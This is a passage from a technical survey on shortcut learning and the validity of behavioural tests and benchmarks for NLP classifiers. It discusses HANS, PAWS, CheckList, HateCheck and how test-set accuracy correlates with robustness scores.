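| RoBERTa-large | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

Across these five models, the correlation between test-set accuracy and the score on the harder test is 0.94 for MNLI and HANS but −0.11 for QQP and PAWS. Both estimates are imprecise with only five models (the 95% interval for the second runs from −0.90 to 0.85), but the contrast is striking because the architectures are the same.

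Tu and colleagues' explanation is that pre-trained models are better at learning from the rare training examples that contradict a shortcut. To test this, they removed the non-entailment pairs with the highest word overlap from MNLI. Accuracy on HANS fell sharply, but it did not when they removed the same number of random pairs. After they removed 6.4% of the training data, most of the pre-trained models scored close to chance. That 6.4% is far more than the 727 pairs with full overlap, so the models probably also learn from pairs with partial overlap.

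A similar experiment on QQP shows that accuracy can stay the same while a capability weakens. Tu and colleagues trained BERT-base on QQP together with several related datasets, then repeated the training without 228 of QQP's 364,000 pairs, all non-duplicates whose words overlapped completely. QQP accuracy stayed at 91.3%, while PAWS accuracy fell from 45.9% to 38.2%. Removing 228 random pairs instead lowered PAWS accuracy only to 44.3%.

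The number of counter-examples a model needs depends on the pattern. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on HANS examples, accuracy quickly reached 100%. On PAWS, whose sentences average 20.7 words compared with 9.2 in HANS, the models had difficulty reaching 90% with nearly 12,000 examples. QQP has only 247 pairs that resemble those in PAWS, which may be why better pre-training helped so little on PAWS.

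The same mechanism explains why BERT-base's HANS accuracy rose until around the tenth pass through the training data, although its MNLI accuracy stopped improving after about three. Longer training added 0.5 points on MNLI and 8.7 on HANS compared with the original HANS study. The model learned the rare pairs more slowly than the rest, and its training error on them took more than 15 passes to approach zero.

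Adding counter-examples has an even larger effect. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs built from the HANS templates to MNLI's training data and retrained four models. The HANS columns show accuracy on the non-entailment half, averaged over the three heuristics.

| Model | MNLI before | MNLI after | HANS before | HANS after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 84.1 | 84.4 | 12 | 100 |
| ESIM | 77.3 | 77.6 | 1 | 100 |
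| SPINN | 67.0 | 63.9 | 6 | 97 |
| DAM | 72.4 | 66.0 | 2 | 67 |

BERT went from almost complete failure to a perfect score while its MNLI accuracy changed by 0.3 points. Its training data included the templates, so this doesn't prove that it had learned syntax in general. DAM, at the bottom of the table, ignores word order and so can't distinguish "The doctor paid the actor" from "The actor paid the doctor". It improved on HANS but lost 6.4 points on MNLI, probably because it could avoid the heuristic's mistakes only by losing some of its correct answers.

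### How the correlation turns negative

Suppose a task has two labels and two usable features. The robust feature gives the right label r% of the time on any data. The shortcut is right 90% of the time in-distribution but only 30% of the time on a behavioural test. If a classifier follows the shortcut on a share s of inputs and the robust feature on the rest, then

in-distribution accuracy = (1 − s) × r + s × 90

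pass rate = (1 − s) × r + s × 30

| What differs between the classifiers | r | s | Accuracy | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on the shortcut | 80 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| | 80 | 0.5 | 85 | 55 |
| | 80 | 1 | 90 | 30 |
| Quality of the robust feature | 70 | 0.5 | 80 | 50 |
| | 80 | 0.5 | 85 | 55 |
| | 90 | 0.5 | 90 | 60 |
| Reliance, when both features are equally good | 90 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| | 90 | 0.5 | 90 | 60 |
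| | 90 | 1 | 90 | 30 |

The first two groups have the same accuracies, but the correlation is −1 in the first and 1 in the second. In the third group accuracy doesn't vary, which is a case of underspecification. More reliance on the shortcut raises accuracy and lowers the pass rate only if r is between 30 and 90. Once the robust feature is right more than 90% of the time, relying on the shortcut lowers both accuracy and the pass rate. A negative correlation could therefore disappear as models improve, which would fit the V-shaped relation between MNLI and ANLI.

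Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) call the negative case "misspecification" in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, and prove that it can occur even in linear regression. In their model, a shortcut is a copy of the label with noise added, and the amount of noise differs between the original and new data. Adding the shortcut lowers the error on the original data whenever it carries information that the other features lack. Adding it raises the error on the new data if the amount of noise changes enough.

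For example, suppose a label has variance 1 and the only feature is a shortcut equal to the label plus independent noise. If the noise has variance 0.25 in training, regression gives the shortcut a weight of 0.8, and the mean squared error falls from 1 to 0.2. On new data, the error is 0.04 + 0.64 × the noise variance. Once that variance exceeds 1.5, six times its training value, using the shortcut gives a larger error than ignoring it.

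Most of Teney and colleagues' evidence comes from images. They took ten networks pre-trained on the tissue images that Miller and colleagues used, and retrained the last layer of each with ten seeds, for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, classifiers with higher accuracy on the original hospitals tended to do worse on the new one. The trend was faint because the accuracies on the original hospitals were very close together. It became obvious when Teney and colleagues also trained classifiers to each rely on different features, which produced a much wider range of accuracies.

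When they kept only the classifiers trained for ten passes and pooled all ten networks, the negative trend disappeared, leaving a vertical line. They argue that earlier studies missed negative correlations for this reason. A researcher who keeps only the models with the best in-distribution accuracy can't find out whether a slightly less accurate one would have done better on other data.

They found some degree of negative relation on four of five further datasets, two of them text. One text task was to assign research abstracts to 172 subject categories, with test abstracts from a different period. The other was to detect toxic comments, where the measure was accuracy on the group the model classified least accurately. On both tasks, the checkpoint at which a fine-tuned BERT-tiny model did best in-distribution was usually not the one at which it did best on the other measure. Part of the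 gap between the two checkpoints' scores comes from how they were chosen, because no checkpoint can beat the one picked for having the highest score. With BERT's weights frozen, the trade-off on toxic comments was minimal.

For NLI, Teney and colleagues rely on a table published by Gokhale and colleagues, and see a clear negative pattern in it on three benchmarks. Gokhale and colleagues' question-answering results, which involve milder changes to the data, show a positive pattern. The NLI evidence is suggestive, but it isn't a test of whether fine-tuned NLI classifiers generally behave this way.

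Incorrect labels can also reverse the correlation. Sanyal and colleagues trained models on handwritten digits whose colour was a clue to the label. The correlation was negative when the models fitted mislabelled training images, but positive when the labels were clean or training stopped early. Longer training, which helped BERT on HANS, could therefore do harm on a noisier dataset.

### Shortcuts in recent fine-tuned models

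A model doesn't necessarily use every cue in the data. *UNMASK* has a language model propose surface patterns. It then edits each pattern out of examples without changing the right answer and checks whether the classifier's confidence drops. Of ten patterns that predict MNLI labels, BERT used nine and RoBERTa used six. One of the strongest patterns is "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, and neither model used it.

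The same procedure found no shortcuts in BERT on two sentiment datasets, although it was run with only one seed. Words like "awful" predict the label because they express the sentiment, so relying on them isn't a mistake. This may partly explain why Gupta and colleagues' sentiment models did so well on challenge sets while their NLI models did poorly.

*UNMASK* also shows that reducing reliance on shortcuts can affect accuracy and robustness very differently. On MNLI, the best method raised BERT's HANS accuracy by 12.6 points and changed its MNLI accuracy by no more than 1.2 points. On toxic comments, another method raised BERT's accuracy on the lowest-scoring group from 59.0% to 71.8% but lowered its average accuracy from 92.6% to 91.0%, so a developer choosing by average accuracy would have kept the original model.

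Better pre-training helped with only one of the two problems. RoBERTa scored 74.5% on HANS, compared with BERT's 52.4%, but did 3.3 points worse than BERT on the worst-served group in the toxicity data.

Correcting for shortcuts doesn't have to lower accuracy, though. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) gives less weight to examples that a hypothesis-only model can solve, and SNLI accuracy was 0.2 points lower without this correction. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) tested a method that looks for cues whose relation to the label stays the same across several sources of data. It rejected several kinds of shortcut, but needed careful tuning for cues that also carried meaning.

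There is much less evidence on large fine-tuned models. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) trained Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on data with a misleading cue in either 10% or 90% of examples. On one instruction-following task, where the models were trained on pairs of better and worse answers, raising the share from 10% to 90% lowered accuracy by 4.2 points for the largest model and 1.6 for the smallest. This is a single comparison on a generative task, but it gives no reason to assume that size alone protects a model from shortcuts.

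### When to expect which correlation

The formula for accuracy also shows where a correlation with a capability can come from. Let R be a model's accuracy on the examples that don't need the capability, and C its accuracy on those that do. Over any set of models,

Cov(accuracy, C) = (1 − q) × Cov(R, C) + q × Var(C)

The second term is the capability's direct contribution to accuracy, which is negligible for HANS. Over the hundred BERT runs, the standard deviation was 12 points for scores on non-entailed lexical overlap pairs and about 0.26 points for MNLI accuracy. If R and C were unrelated, the correlation would be roughly q × 12/0.26, which is 0.03 with McCoy and colleagues' count of counter-examples and 0.09 with Tu and colleagues' count. Any stronger correlation has to come from the first term, which depends on why the models differ.

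If the models differ in something that improves both R and C, such as the amount of pre-training, the correlation should be positive. This is usually the case when comparing architectures. If the models differ only in their random seeds, R and C may be unrelated, and the correlation should be close to zero. If they differ mainly in how much they rely on a shortcut that is more accurate in-distribution than their other ways of finding the answer, the correlation should be negative.

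That last condition is hard for the lexical overlap heuristic to meet on fully overlapping pairs alone. The heuristic is right for 89% of these pairs, so it helps only models that would otherwise get fewer of them right. Such pairs make up 0.6% of MNLI, so even a five-point gain on them would add just 0.03 points to overall accuracy. For MNLI accuracy to have a clearly negative correlation with HANS accuracy, the heuristic would also have to help on many partially overlapping pairs.

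The choice of test data matters as much as the choice of models. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive conditions under which new data expose a model's reliance on shortcuts. They show that under these conditions, accuracy on the original test data no longer has its usual positive correlation with accuracy on the new data. Most of the leading out-of-distribution datasets they examined still showed this correlation, so these datasets probably reveal little about shortcuts.

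A positive correlation across a whole test set can also hide negative correlations within parts of it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard test sets for examples on which more accurate models do worse. Such a search will turn up a few by chance, but some of the subsets they found had a coherent theme and contained more than half of the test set.

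## Whether behavioural tests agree with each other and measure what they claim

A behavioural test may also correlate weakly with accuracy because it doesn't measure the ability it is named after. Psychologists call this a lack of construct validity. One check is whether the test agrees with other tests of the same ability. Disagreement between tests also limits how well accuracy can predict both. If two tests correlate at r, accuracy can't correlate above √((1 + r)/2) with both of them, which is 0.77 when r is 0.2.

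### Agreement beyond accuracy

Two tests can correlate merely because both scores rise as a model learns the task. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, remove this shared influence with a partial correlation. They fine-tune a model on an NLI dataset and, at each checkpoint, measure its in-distribution accuracy and its accuracy on several out-of-distribution test sets. The calculation then has three steps:

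1. For each test set, fit a curve that predicts the score from in-distribution accuracy.
2. At each checkpoint, subtract the predicted score from the actual one. This residual is the checkpoint's effective robustness.
3. Compute Pearson's r between the residuals for one test set and those for another.

In this made-up example, the fitted lines predict 50, 55, 60 and 65 on test A, and 40, 48, 56 and 64 on test B.

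| Accuracy | Test A | Test B | Residual A | Residual B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 52 | 38 | +2 | −2 |
| 70 | 53 | 50 | −2 | +2 |
| 80 | 58 | 58 | −2 | +2 |
| 90 | 67 | 62 | +2 | −2 |

The scores on A and B correlate at 0.85, but their partial correlation, controlling for accuracy, is −1. Whenever the model does better on A than its accuracy predicts, it does worse than predicted on B.

If the curves are straight lines, the partial correlation follows from the three ordinary ones:

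partial r = (r_AB − r_A · r_B) / √[(1 − r_A²)(1 − r_B²)]

where r_A and r_B are the two tests' correlations with accuracy. If both are 0.7 and the tests correlate with each other at 0.6, the partial correlation is only 0.22. Boglioni and colleagues mainly used a more flexible curve, but the choice made little difference.

They studied two families of generative models, OPT (2.7 to 30 billion parameters) and OLMo2 (7 to 32 billion). They trained each model three times on at most 128 examples from SNLI or MNLI, and tested it on the other of these two and on six further sets. They removed all "neutral" examples, so guessing would score 50%. These are the mean accuracies, in per cent, of the largest models after training on 128 SNLI examples:

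| Test set | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in-distribution) | 96.1 | 98.0 |
| MNLI | 86.0 | 84.1 |
| SciTail (science exam questions) | 76.8 | 60.7 |
| RTE (general inference) | 70.7 | 70.9 |
| HANS | 58.8 | 66.7 |
| ANLI | 53.0 | 65.4 |
| WNLI (what a pronoun refers to) | 52.0 | 73.9 |
| PAWS | 49.7 | 69.6 |

Someone who tested OPT 30B only on MNLI would conclude that it generalises well, yet it did no better than guessing on PAWS.

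The partial correlations showed no stable pattern. The same two test sets could correlate positively for one model and negatively for another. The correlations didn't become consistently stronger in larger models, and neither training set gave a clearer pattern than the other.

This is a good reason to use several test sets, but weaker evidence that the sets measure unrelated abilities. After SNLI training, OPT models of every size scored between 48.6% and 50.6% on PAWS, so their residuals there may be mostly noise. Boglioni and colleagues also fitted each curve to all three runs together, which mixes lasting differences between runs with changes during a run. They acknowledge that they tested no larger models, studied only NLI and couldn't rule out that the pre-training data contained some of the test sets. Training on 128 examples is also very different from the usual fine-tuning on all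 of MNLI.

The results differ somewhat for their finished models. Across the seven models trained on 128 SNLI examples, a new calculation from the published means gives a correlation of 0.96 between SNLI and MNLI accuracy, but only 0.12 between SNLI and HANS. HANS and PAWS correlate at 0.89. Both contain sentence pairs that share most of their words, so they should agree if they are valid tests. However, much of this correlation arises because OLMo2 models generally did better than OPT models on both tests. Seven models are also too few for a precise estimate.

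### Eighteen tests of one ability

Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023), in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, compared tests meant to measure compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. Most of the tasks involve translating a sentence into a formal representation, such as a database query. (Boglioni and colleagues wrongly describe this as an NLI study.) Sun and colleagues trained six kinds of model, including T5 and networks without pre-training, on 18 splits of four datasets into training and test data. One split puts the longest examples in the test set. For each of the 153 pairs of splits, they computed Kendall's τ between the two model rankings.

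The average τ between two tests was 0.22, which means that they agreed on the better of two models about 61% of the time, ignoring ties. Only ten of the 153 pairs of tests reached 0.7. Training noise can't explain the low average, because the average agreement between different runs on the same test was 0.76.

The source of the sentences mattered at least as much as the kind of generalisation:

| Tests compared | Mean τ |
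|---|---|
| Both with human-written data | 0.54 |
| Both with rule-generated data | 0.22 |
| One of each | 0.19 |
| Same dataset, different kinds of division | 0.38 |
| Different datasets, same kind of division | 0.32 |
| Different datasets, longest examples held out | 0.16 |

Vocabulary also affected the results. When Sun and colleagues replaced some words with meaningless strings, the pre-trained models' scores fell sharply, but the other models' scores did not. Depending on the test, the models' new ranking correlated with the old one at between 0.23 and 0.69.

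With only six kinds of model, any single τ is very imprecise, and none of the tasks is classification. The general result still gives reason to doubt that a test's name describes what it measures. Five of the ten pairs that agreed best included an ordinary random split, and in those cases conventional held-out accuracy predicted a compositional test better than most compositional tests predicted each other.

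A suite's average score has a similar weakness because it depends on the mix of tests. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) compared several ways of sampling questions for an English benchmark of general-purpose models. A model's accuracy varied by an average of 3.4 points across sampling methods, and the ranking of some pairs of models reversed.

### What a pass can prove

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) introduced the contrast sets that Gupta and colleagues later used, and warned that such sets have "solely negative predictive power". Mislabelling a lightly edited example shows that a model has a weakness there, but a model that labels every edited example correctly may still fail on edits that nobody thought of, because there are far too many possible edits to write out and label. Gardner and colleagues say the same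 of ordinary test sets and other challenge sets.

A perfect score on a behavioural test can establish little. Suppose a model passes every case from 30 templates about negation. Even if the templates were a random sample of all the ways to use negation, the model could still fail on up to roughly 9.5% of those ways (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). Adding cases to the same templates does little to lower this limit, because a model tends to pass or fail cases from the same template together. In practice, the templates aren't a random sample, because people write the ones that occur to them.

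"Solely" is slightly too strong, because passing a test can rule out a particular shortcut, even though it can't show that the model understands syntax. For example, a model that scores 95% on the non-entailment half of HANS can't be following the lexical overlap heuristic on those sentences.

The choice of test cases can also distort comparisons between models. A test built from sentences that BERT gets wrong will make RoBERTa look better than it should by comparison. To avoid concentrating on one model's mistakes, Gardner and colleagues had experts edit the examples without watching how a model responded. Accuracy on their ten contrast sets was still up to 25% lower than on the original tests.

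### Inoculation by fine-tuning

Failing a behavioural test does not show whether the training data lacked relevant examples, the model is unable to learn the skill, or the test is odd. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed an experiment to distinguish these causes. They take a model that does well on the original test set and badly on a challenge set, train it further on a small number of challenge examples, and measure both scores again. They stop training when accuracy on the original development set has not improved for five passes.

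They tried this on five of Naik and colleagues' stress tests, using the older NLI models ESIM and DAM. There are three possible outcomes:

- **The challenge score rises and the original score holds.** The original training data probably lacked variety. This happened on the word-overlap and negation tests, where 100 examples, less than 0.03% of the size of MNLI's training set, closed over 90% of ESIM's gap.
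- **Neither score changes much.** The model probably can't learn what the test requires, at least from so few examples. This happened with spelling errors and with premises lengthened by a repeated phrase. A version of ESIM that also read individual characters did no better on spelling.
- **The original score falls.** The challenge data conflict with the original data in some way, often because of a quirk in one of them. This happened with the numerical test. ESIM closed the whole gap after 100 examples, and DAM after 750, but both became substantially less accurate on MNLI.

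Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules score above 80% on the numerical test. For instance, 35% of the test's hypotheses contain "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those are labelled "neutral". A high score is therefore poor evidence of numerical reasoning, and a weak correlation between that score and MNLI accuracy is little help in judging whether accurate models reason better about numbers.

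The first outcome is also less reassuring than it looks. In the word-overlap test, the added phrase "and true is true" never affects the answer, so a model can close the gap by learning to ignore those four words. Question answering provides a clearer case. Training on 400 examples from a set that adds a distracting sentence to each passage closed more than 60% of one model's gap, but the model's score on the original test fell. The distracting sentence always came last, so the model could learn to ignore the end of the passage. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) repeats the concern that this kind of training fits a model to quirks of the challenge set.

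Inoculation is uninformative when nearly all the challenge examples have the same label. Every pair in the antonym stress test is a contradiction, so a model could get every pair right by always answering "contradiction".

After training on pairs similar to those in HANS, BERT scored perfectly on HANS and lost no accuracy on MNLI, which resembles the first outcome. McCoy and colleagues used a large set of 30,000 pairs and retrained the model from the start, but the result still suggests that BERT's failures came more from missing examples than from its architecture. Later encoders sometimes still show the trade-off. When *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) gave RoBERTa-large 100 to 300 altered examples of inference from tables, the model's accuracy rose on the harder altered examples and fell on the original test sets.

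### Training on HateCheck

If training on a behavioural test teaches a capability, the model should also improve on related tests it hasn't seen. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) examined this for hate speech detection in *Checking HateCheck*. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) based HateCheck on earlier research and interviews with civil society groups. Its 3,728 cases cover 29 "functionalities", such as threats, insults with spaces between the letters, and quotations of hate speech by people who condemn it. The functionalities belong to 11 classes, such as negation and spelling variations, and many cases name one of seven groups of people.

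Luz de Araujo and Roth fine-tuned BERT-base on one of two collections of labelled tweets, then on part of HateCheck. In separate experiments they held out each functionality, each class and each group of people.

| Test data | Effect of training on HateCheck |
|---|---|
| New cases of the functionalities used in training | Large improvement |
| A held-out group of people | Improvement |
| A held-out functionality | Smaller improvement |
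| A held-out class of functionalities | Slight, non-significant decline |
| The original tweet task | Significant decline |

The model generalised best to new groups, probably because HateCheck uses the same templates for all seven groups and changes only the group's name. It also generalised to new functionalities if it had seen others from the same class, but the benefit disappeared if it had not.

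After the extra training, BERT misclassified a harmless tweet that asked for a scholarship in spaced-out letters. The probability it gave to "not hateful" fell from 98.5% to 1.4%. All the spaced-out sentences in HateCheck are hateful, so BERT seems to have learned to treat the spacing as a sign of hate. But it also began to correctly label an abusive tweet about men as hateful, although men aren't among HateCheck's seven groups.

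Luz de Araujo and Roth attribute the decline on tweets to overfitting and to the difference between tweets and test cases. The share of hateful examples may also have contributed, since it is about 69% in HateCheck (by a count of the published cases) but 5% to 6% in the tweets. A model that learns to predict hate too often will wrongly label many ordinary tweets as hateful. DECK's training experiment has a similar weakness, since most of its improved scores were no better than those of a model that always predicts "depressed".

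In a larger follow-up, *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023) used the CheckList suites for sentiment, duplicate questions and reading comprehension. They combined the average pass rate and the original-task score in a harmonic mean, which is low if either is low. The last three columns of the table give this score for tests that the training covered and for held-out tests.

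| Task and training | Original task | Covered tests | Held-out functionality | Held-out class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, task data only | 91.7 | – | 72.9 | 72.9 |
| … then tests | 82.3 | 90.3 | 86.6 | 81.0 |
| … then tests and task data | 90.8 | 93.9 | 90.0 | 80.4 |
| Duplicate questions, task data only | 91.3 | – | 74.7 | 74.7 |
| … then tests | 89.4 | 93.3 | 80.1 | 75.8 |
| … then tests and task data | 91.8 | 94.3 | 79.2 | 75.9 |
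| Reading, task data only | 84.6 | – | 67.6 | 67.6 |
| … then tests | 3.8 | 7.3 | 7.0 | 6.9 |
| … then tests and task data | 83.4 | 89.8 | 68.2 | 63.5 |

On sentiment, training on the tests alone lowered accuracy by nine points, while the combined score of 90.3 implies that the model passed almost every covered test. Mixing in the original data prevented most of the loss and preserved real gains on held-out sentiment tests. But the gains on held-out classes of tests were tiny for duplicate-question detection and absent for reading comprehension.

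In an extreme case, the reading model trained only on tests got nearly all the minimum functionality tests right but answered only 3.8% of ordinary questions exactly. Some of the reading models gave the same useless answer, such as a full stop, to every ordinary question and every invariance test. A sentiment model trained only on invariance and directional tests behaved similarly. It labelled 95% of film-review sentences negative and gave more than 99% of the minimum functionality cases a label other than negative.

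Similar sentences can also require opposite answers. "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" means the same with the names swapped, but "Is Matthew lying to Nicole?" doesn't. A model trained on only one of these patterns tends to give that pattern's answer to both, so it can do worse on the other pattern than a model trained on neither.

Luz de Araujo and Roth advise against training on behavioural tests for now. If a model has been trained on them, its pass rate on those tests largely measures how well it fits them. A study that pooled such models with ordinary ones could find a negative correlation between accuracy and pass rate merely because the extra training raised pass rates and lowered accuracy.

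### Wrong labels and unnatural sentences

The expected answers in a behavioural test can be wrong. CheckList's suite for duplicate questions has a test called "Order does matter for asymmetric relations", with pairs such as "Is Rachel faithful to Christian?" and "Is Christian faithful to Rachel?". The released version labelled these pairs as duplicates, so a model that understood every question would have scored 0% on this test. Luz de Araujo and Roth reversed the labels in their 2023 study.

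Scattered errors do less damage. Suppose a test has two labels, a share e of its cases have the wrong one, and these errors are unrelated to the model's own mistakes. A model that is truly right on a share p of cases then has

pass rate = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

With e = 10%:

| True accuracy | Pass rate | Share of failures caused by wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 74.0 | 31 |
| 95 | 86.0 | 68 |
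| 99 | 89.2 | 92 |

The models keep the same ranking, but the differences between them shrink by a fifth. If more than half of the labels were wrong, the ranking would reverse. The last column matters more as models improve, because mistakes in the test will account for a growing share of their apparent failures.

Huang, He and colleagues (2022), in *AEON*, checked such failures by hand. They used CheckList's edits and three other methods to alter 8,000 texts from five datasets. BERT models seemed to fail on 3,262 of them. Three people rated each of 500 sampled failures. The expected label was wrong in 44% of them, the wording was unnatural in 57%, and the edit had changed the meaning in 71%. If the sample is representative, only about 1,830 of the 3,262 failures were genuine, or 23% of all cases instead of 41%. (The paper gives 1,435 as the number of genuine failures, but that is the number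 of false alarms.)

In one case, a program replaced "frustrating" with "sparkling" in a negative film review and kept the negative label. The results don't show how CheckList's edits compare with those from the other three methods, which may well be worse because those methods search for edits that make a model fail. The 44% also applies only to apparent failures, where wrong labels are bound to be more common.

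Newer ways of generating tests can also produce wrong labels. *Automatic Generation of Behavioral Test Cases For Natural Language Processing* (2024) uses a language model to turn product reviews into short test cases. A negative review that praises a toy's quality but complains about its price can produce the case "The quality of the toy is pretty good!", labelled "negative". To correct such errors, Llama 2 relabelled the cases and a person checked them. Röttger and colleagues also had annotators validate the HateCheck cases, which should make their labels more reliable than an unchecked generator's.

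A test sentence can also be worded unnaturally, even when its label is right. Failing on a garbled sentence is a real error, but it may not predict errors on text that people write. In Sun and colleagues' study, rule-generated and human-written tests agreed poorly, which is a reason to be cautious about templates in general.

### Arbitrary thresholds

A pass rate also depends on cut-offs, such as the range from 1/3 to 2/3 that Ribeiro and colleagues counted as neutral. Luz de Araujo and Roth found that BERT's average confidence on the sentiment suite was 0.97, so its predictions rarely fall in that range. Its failures on neutral sentences may reflect its high confidence more than an inability to recognise neutral statements.

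Confidence affects directional tests too. If a model gives a tweet a 0.97 probability of being positive, that probability can't rise by more than 0.03, so the model passes any test that allows a rise of 0.1, even if it misunderstands the added sentence. When the probability falls, the same change in log-odds can pass or fail depending on the starting probability. Suppose an added compliment wrongly lowers the log-odds of "positive" by 1.5. A probability of 0.97 drops to 0.88, which passes a test that allows a fall of 0.1, but a probability of 0.80 drops to 0.47, which fails.

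A model's pass rate can change even if all its labels stay the same. Dividing all its log-odds by 2 makes the model less confident but leaves its accuracy unchanged. More predictions then count as neutral, and pass rates on directional tests can rise or fall. Two models with equal accuracy could therefore differ on these tests only because one is more confident, which would weaken the correlation between accuracy and pass rates even if both handled language equally well.

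Confidence may also be the wrong thing to measure in directional tests that add "very" or "really" and expect the model's confidence not to fall. "Very good" is a stronger opinion than "good" but not necessarily a more obvious one, and a model can be certain that a mild compliment is positive. Luz de Araujo and Roth suggest testing intensity only in models that predict a numerical or finely graded sentiment score. For ordinary classifiers, testers could at least report pass rates at several cut-offs and the model's average confidence.

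## What a weak correlation says about a benchmark

When accuracy and pass rate correlate weakly, the problem may be the benchmark, not the behavioural test. Benchmarks, like behavioural tests, need construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) treats as a question of how well a score supports claims about the ability it stands for. A classifier's 90% accuracy on a benchmark may not support any claim about "language understanding".

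### The parts of construct validity

Psychologists developed the concept for traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. It has several parts, and a benchmark can do well on one and badly on another.

Content validity is how fully a test's items cover the important aspects of the ability it is meant to measure. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, use GLUE as an example of poor coverage. Its creators informally surveyed colleagues, received 30 proposals for tasks, and filtered them largely by practical criteria such as licensing, data format and whether models still had room to improve. Raji and colleagues object that the chosen tasks don't systematically cover the skills that understanding requires, and that they neglect negation and pragmatics (what people mean beyond their literal words). Some GLUE sentences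 do contain negations, but BERT's CheckList failures showed that a benchmark can include negations without testing whether a model can handle them.

Convergent validity means that tests of the same ability agree. SNLI and MNLI accuracy agreed closely across the models that Boglioni and colleagues trained on SNLI, but Sun and colleagues' tests of compositional generalisation often ranked models differently.

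A test has discriminant validity if it doesn't correlate strongly with things it isn't supposed to measure. Benchmarks for general-purpose models often fall short of this. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* applies factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying abilities behind many scores, to results from a public leaderboard of open models. The analysis produces one dominant factor that appears to stand in for model size, so a high "reasoning" score may largely reflect the model's size. The thesis proposes an alternative in which size influences abilities, and abilities influence scores with some measurement error. This alternative predicts results on held-out benchmarks better than earlier methods based on scaling laws.

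A score has predictive validity if it forecasts later performance. GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, is weak in this respect. Bean and colleagues note that models do significantly worse on new problems of a similar type, probably because some of the original problems leaked into training data.

A weak correlation between MNLI accuracy and HANS scores looks like a failure of convergent validity, since both tests require a model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A weak correlation between accuracy on film reviews and scores on a pronoun resolution test would be much less surprising.

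### The argument against the benchmark

People present a high benchmark score as evidence that a model understands language. A behavioural test isolates one part of that understanding. The argument from weak correlation is that if models with higher benchmark scores don't do better on that part, the benchmark must be measuring something else.

People do make the broad claim. GLUE stands for General Language Understanding Evaluation, and Microsoft described its DeBERTa model's better-than-human score on SuperGLUE, GLUE's harder successor, as a milestone "toward general AI" (quoted by Raji and colleagues). A DeBERTa-large model, not necessarily the same version, got 30% of the cases wrong in the NLI CheckList by Tarunesh and colleagues. The linguist Emily Bender, a co-author of the paper by Raji and colleagues, told The Markup for *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests* (2024) that in every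 case Bender knew of, the benchmark's creators hadn't established that it measured understanding. But the argument doesn't apply to a company that uses SST-2 accuracy only to choose a classifier for film reviews, because that company doesn't make the broad claim.

The behavioural test must also isolate a real part of the ability. There is reasonable evidence that HANS does, since linguists did very well on it. The case for the numerical stress test is weak, because a model can do well on it without doing any arithmetic. Even a sound test may isolate a part that rarely matters. Bowman and Dahl (2021) warn in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that expert-written examples tend to concentrate on phenomena researchers already study.

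Whether test-set accuracy and behavioural scores diverge depends on which models are compared. Bowman and Dahl propose that if a benchmark is valid, any clear improvement on it should bring a similar improvement on other valid and reasonable data for the same task and kind of text. This principle covers only clear improvements, and most of McCoy and colleagues' hundred BERT runs were too close in MNLI accuracy to tell apart, so the differences in their HANS scores don't violate it. RoBERTa-large was clearly more accurate than BERT-base, and it also did better on most of the NLI CheckList. The other data must also be reasonable, because anyone can build a test on which a model scores 0% by collecting that model's mistakes.

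The argument also assumes that a good measure of a whole ability will track each of its parts. This isn't always true. Suppose a benchmark perfectly measures k skills and averages them with equal weight. If the skills have the same spread across models and correlate with one another at ρ, the total correlates with each skill at

√{[1 + (k − 1)ρ] / k}

If a benchmark score is the average of ten skills that vary independently and by the same amount, its correlation with any one skill is only 0.32. If the skills correlate with each other at 0.5, that rises to 0.74. A valid summary can therefore be a poor guide to any one skill, especially among fine-tuning runs, where there is little reason to expect unrelated skills to rise and fall together.

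A low pass rate is usually a stronger objection to a benchmark than a weak correlation. BERT-base scored 0% on the HANS pairs that swap subject and object, which shows that a model can score high on MNLI without being able to tell who did what to whom. This is true regardless of how the two scores correlate across other models.

### Other explanations and how to check them

An invalid benchmark is only one possible cause of a weak correlation. Each of the others has a fairly direct check.

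| Explanation | Check | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Few benchmark examples need the capability | Count them, then add more | The correlation rises |
| The behavioural test is flawed | Have people answer a sample, and write new cases for the same capability | People reject the labels, or models rank differently on the new cases |
| The scores are noisy | Split each test in half and compare the halves | The halves disagree about which models are better |
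| The models are too similar | Correlate the benchmark with another ordinary test set over the same models | That correlation is weak too |
| The task doesn't need the capability | Examine a random sample of the texts the classifier will receive | Hardly any correct labels depend on it |

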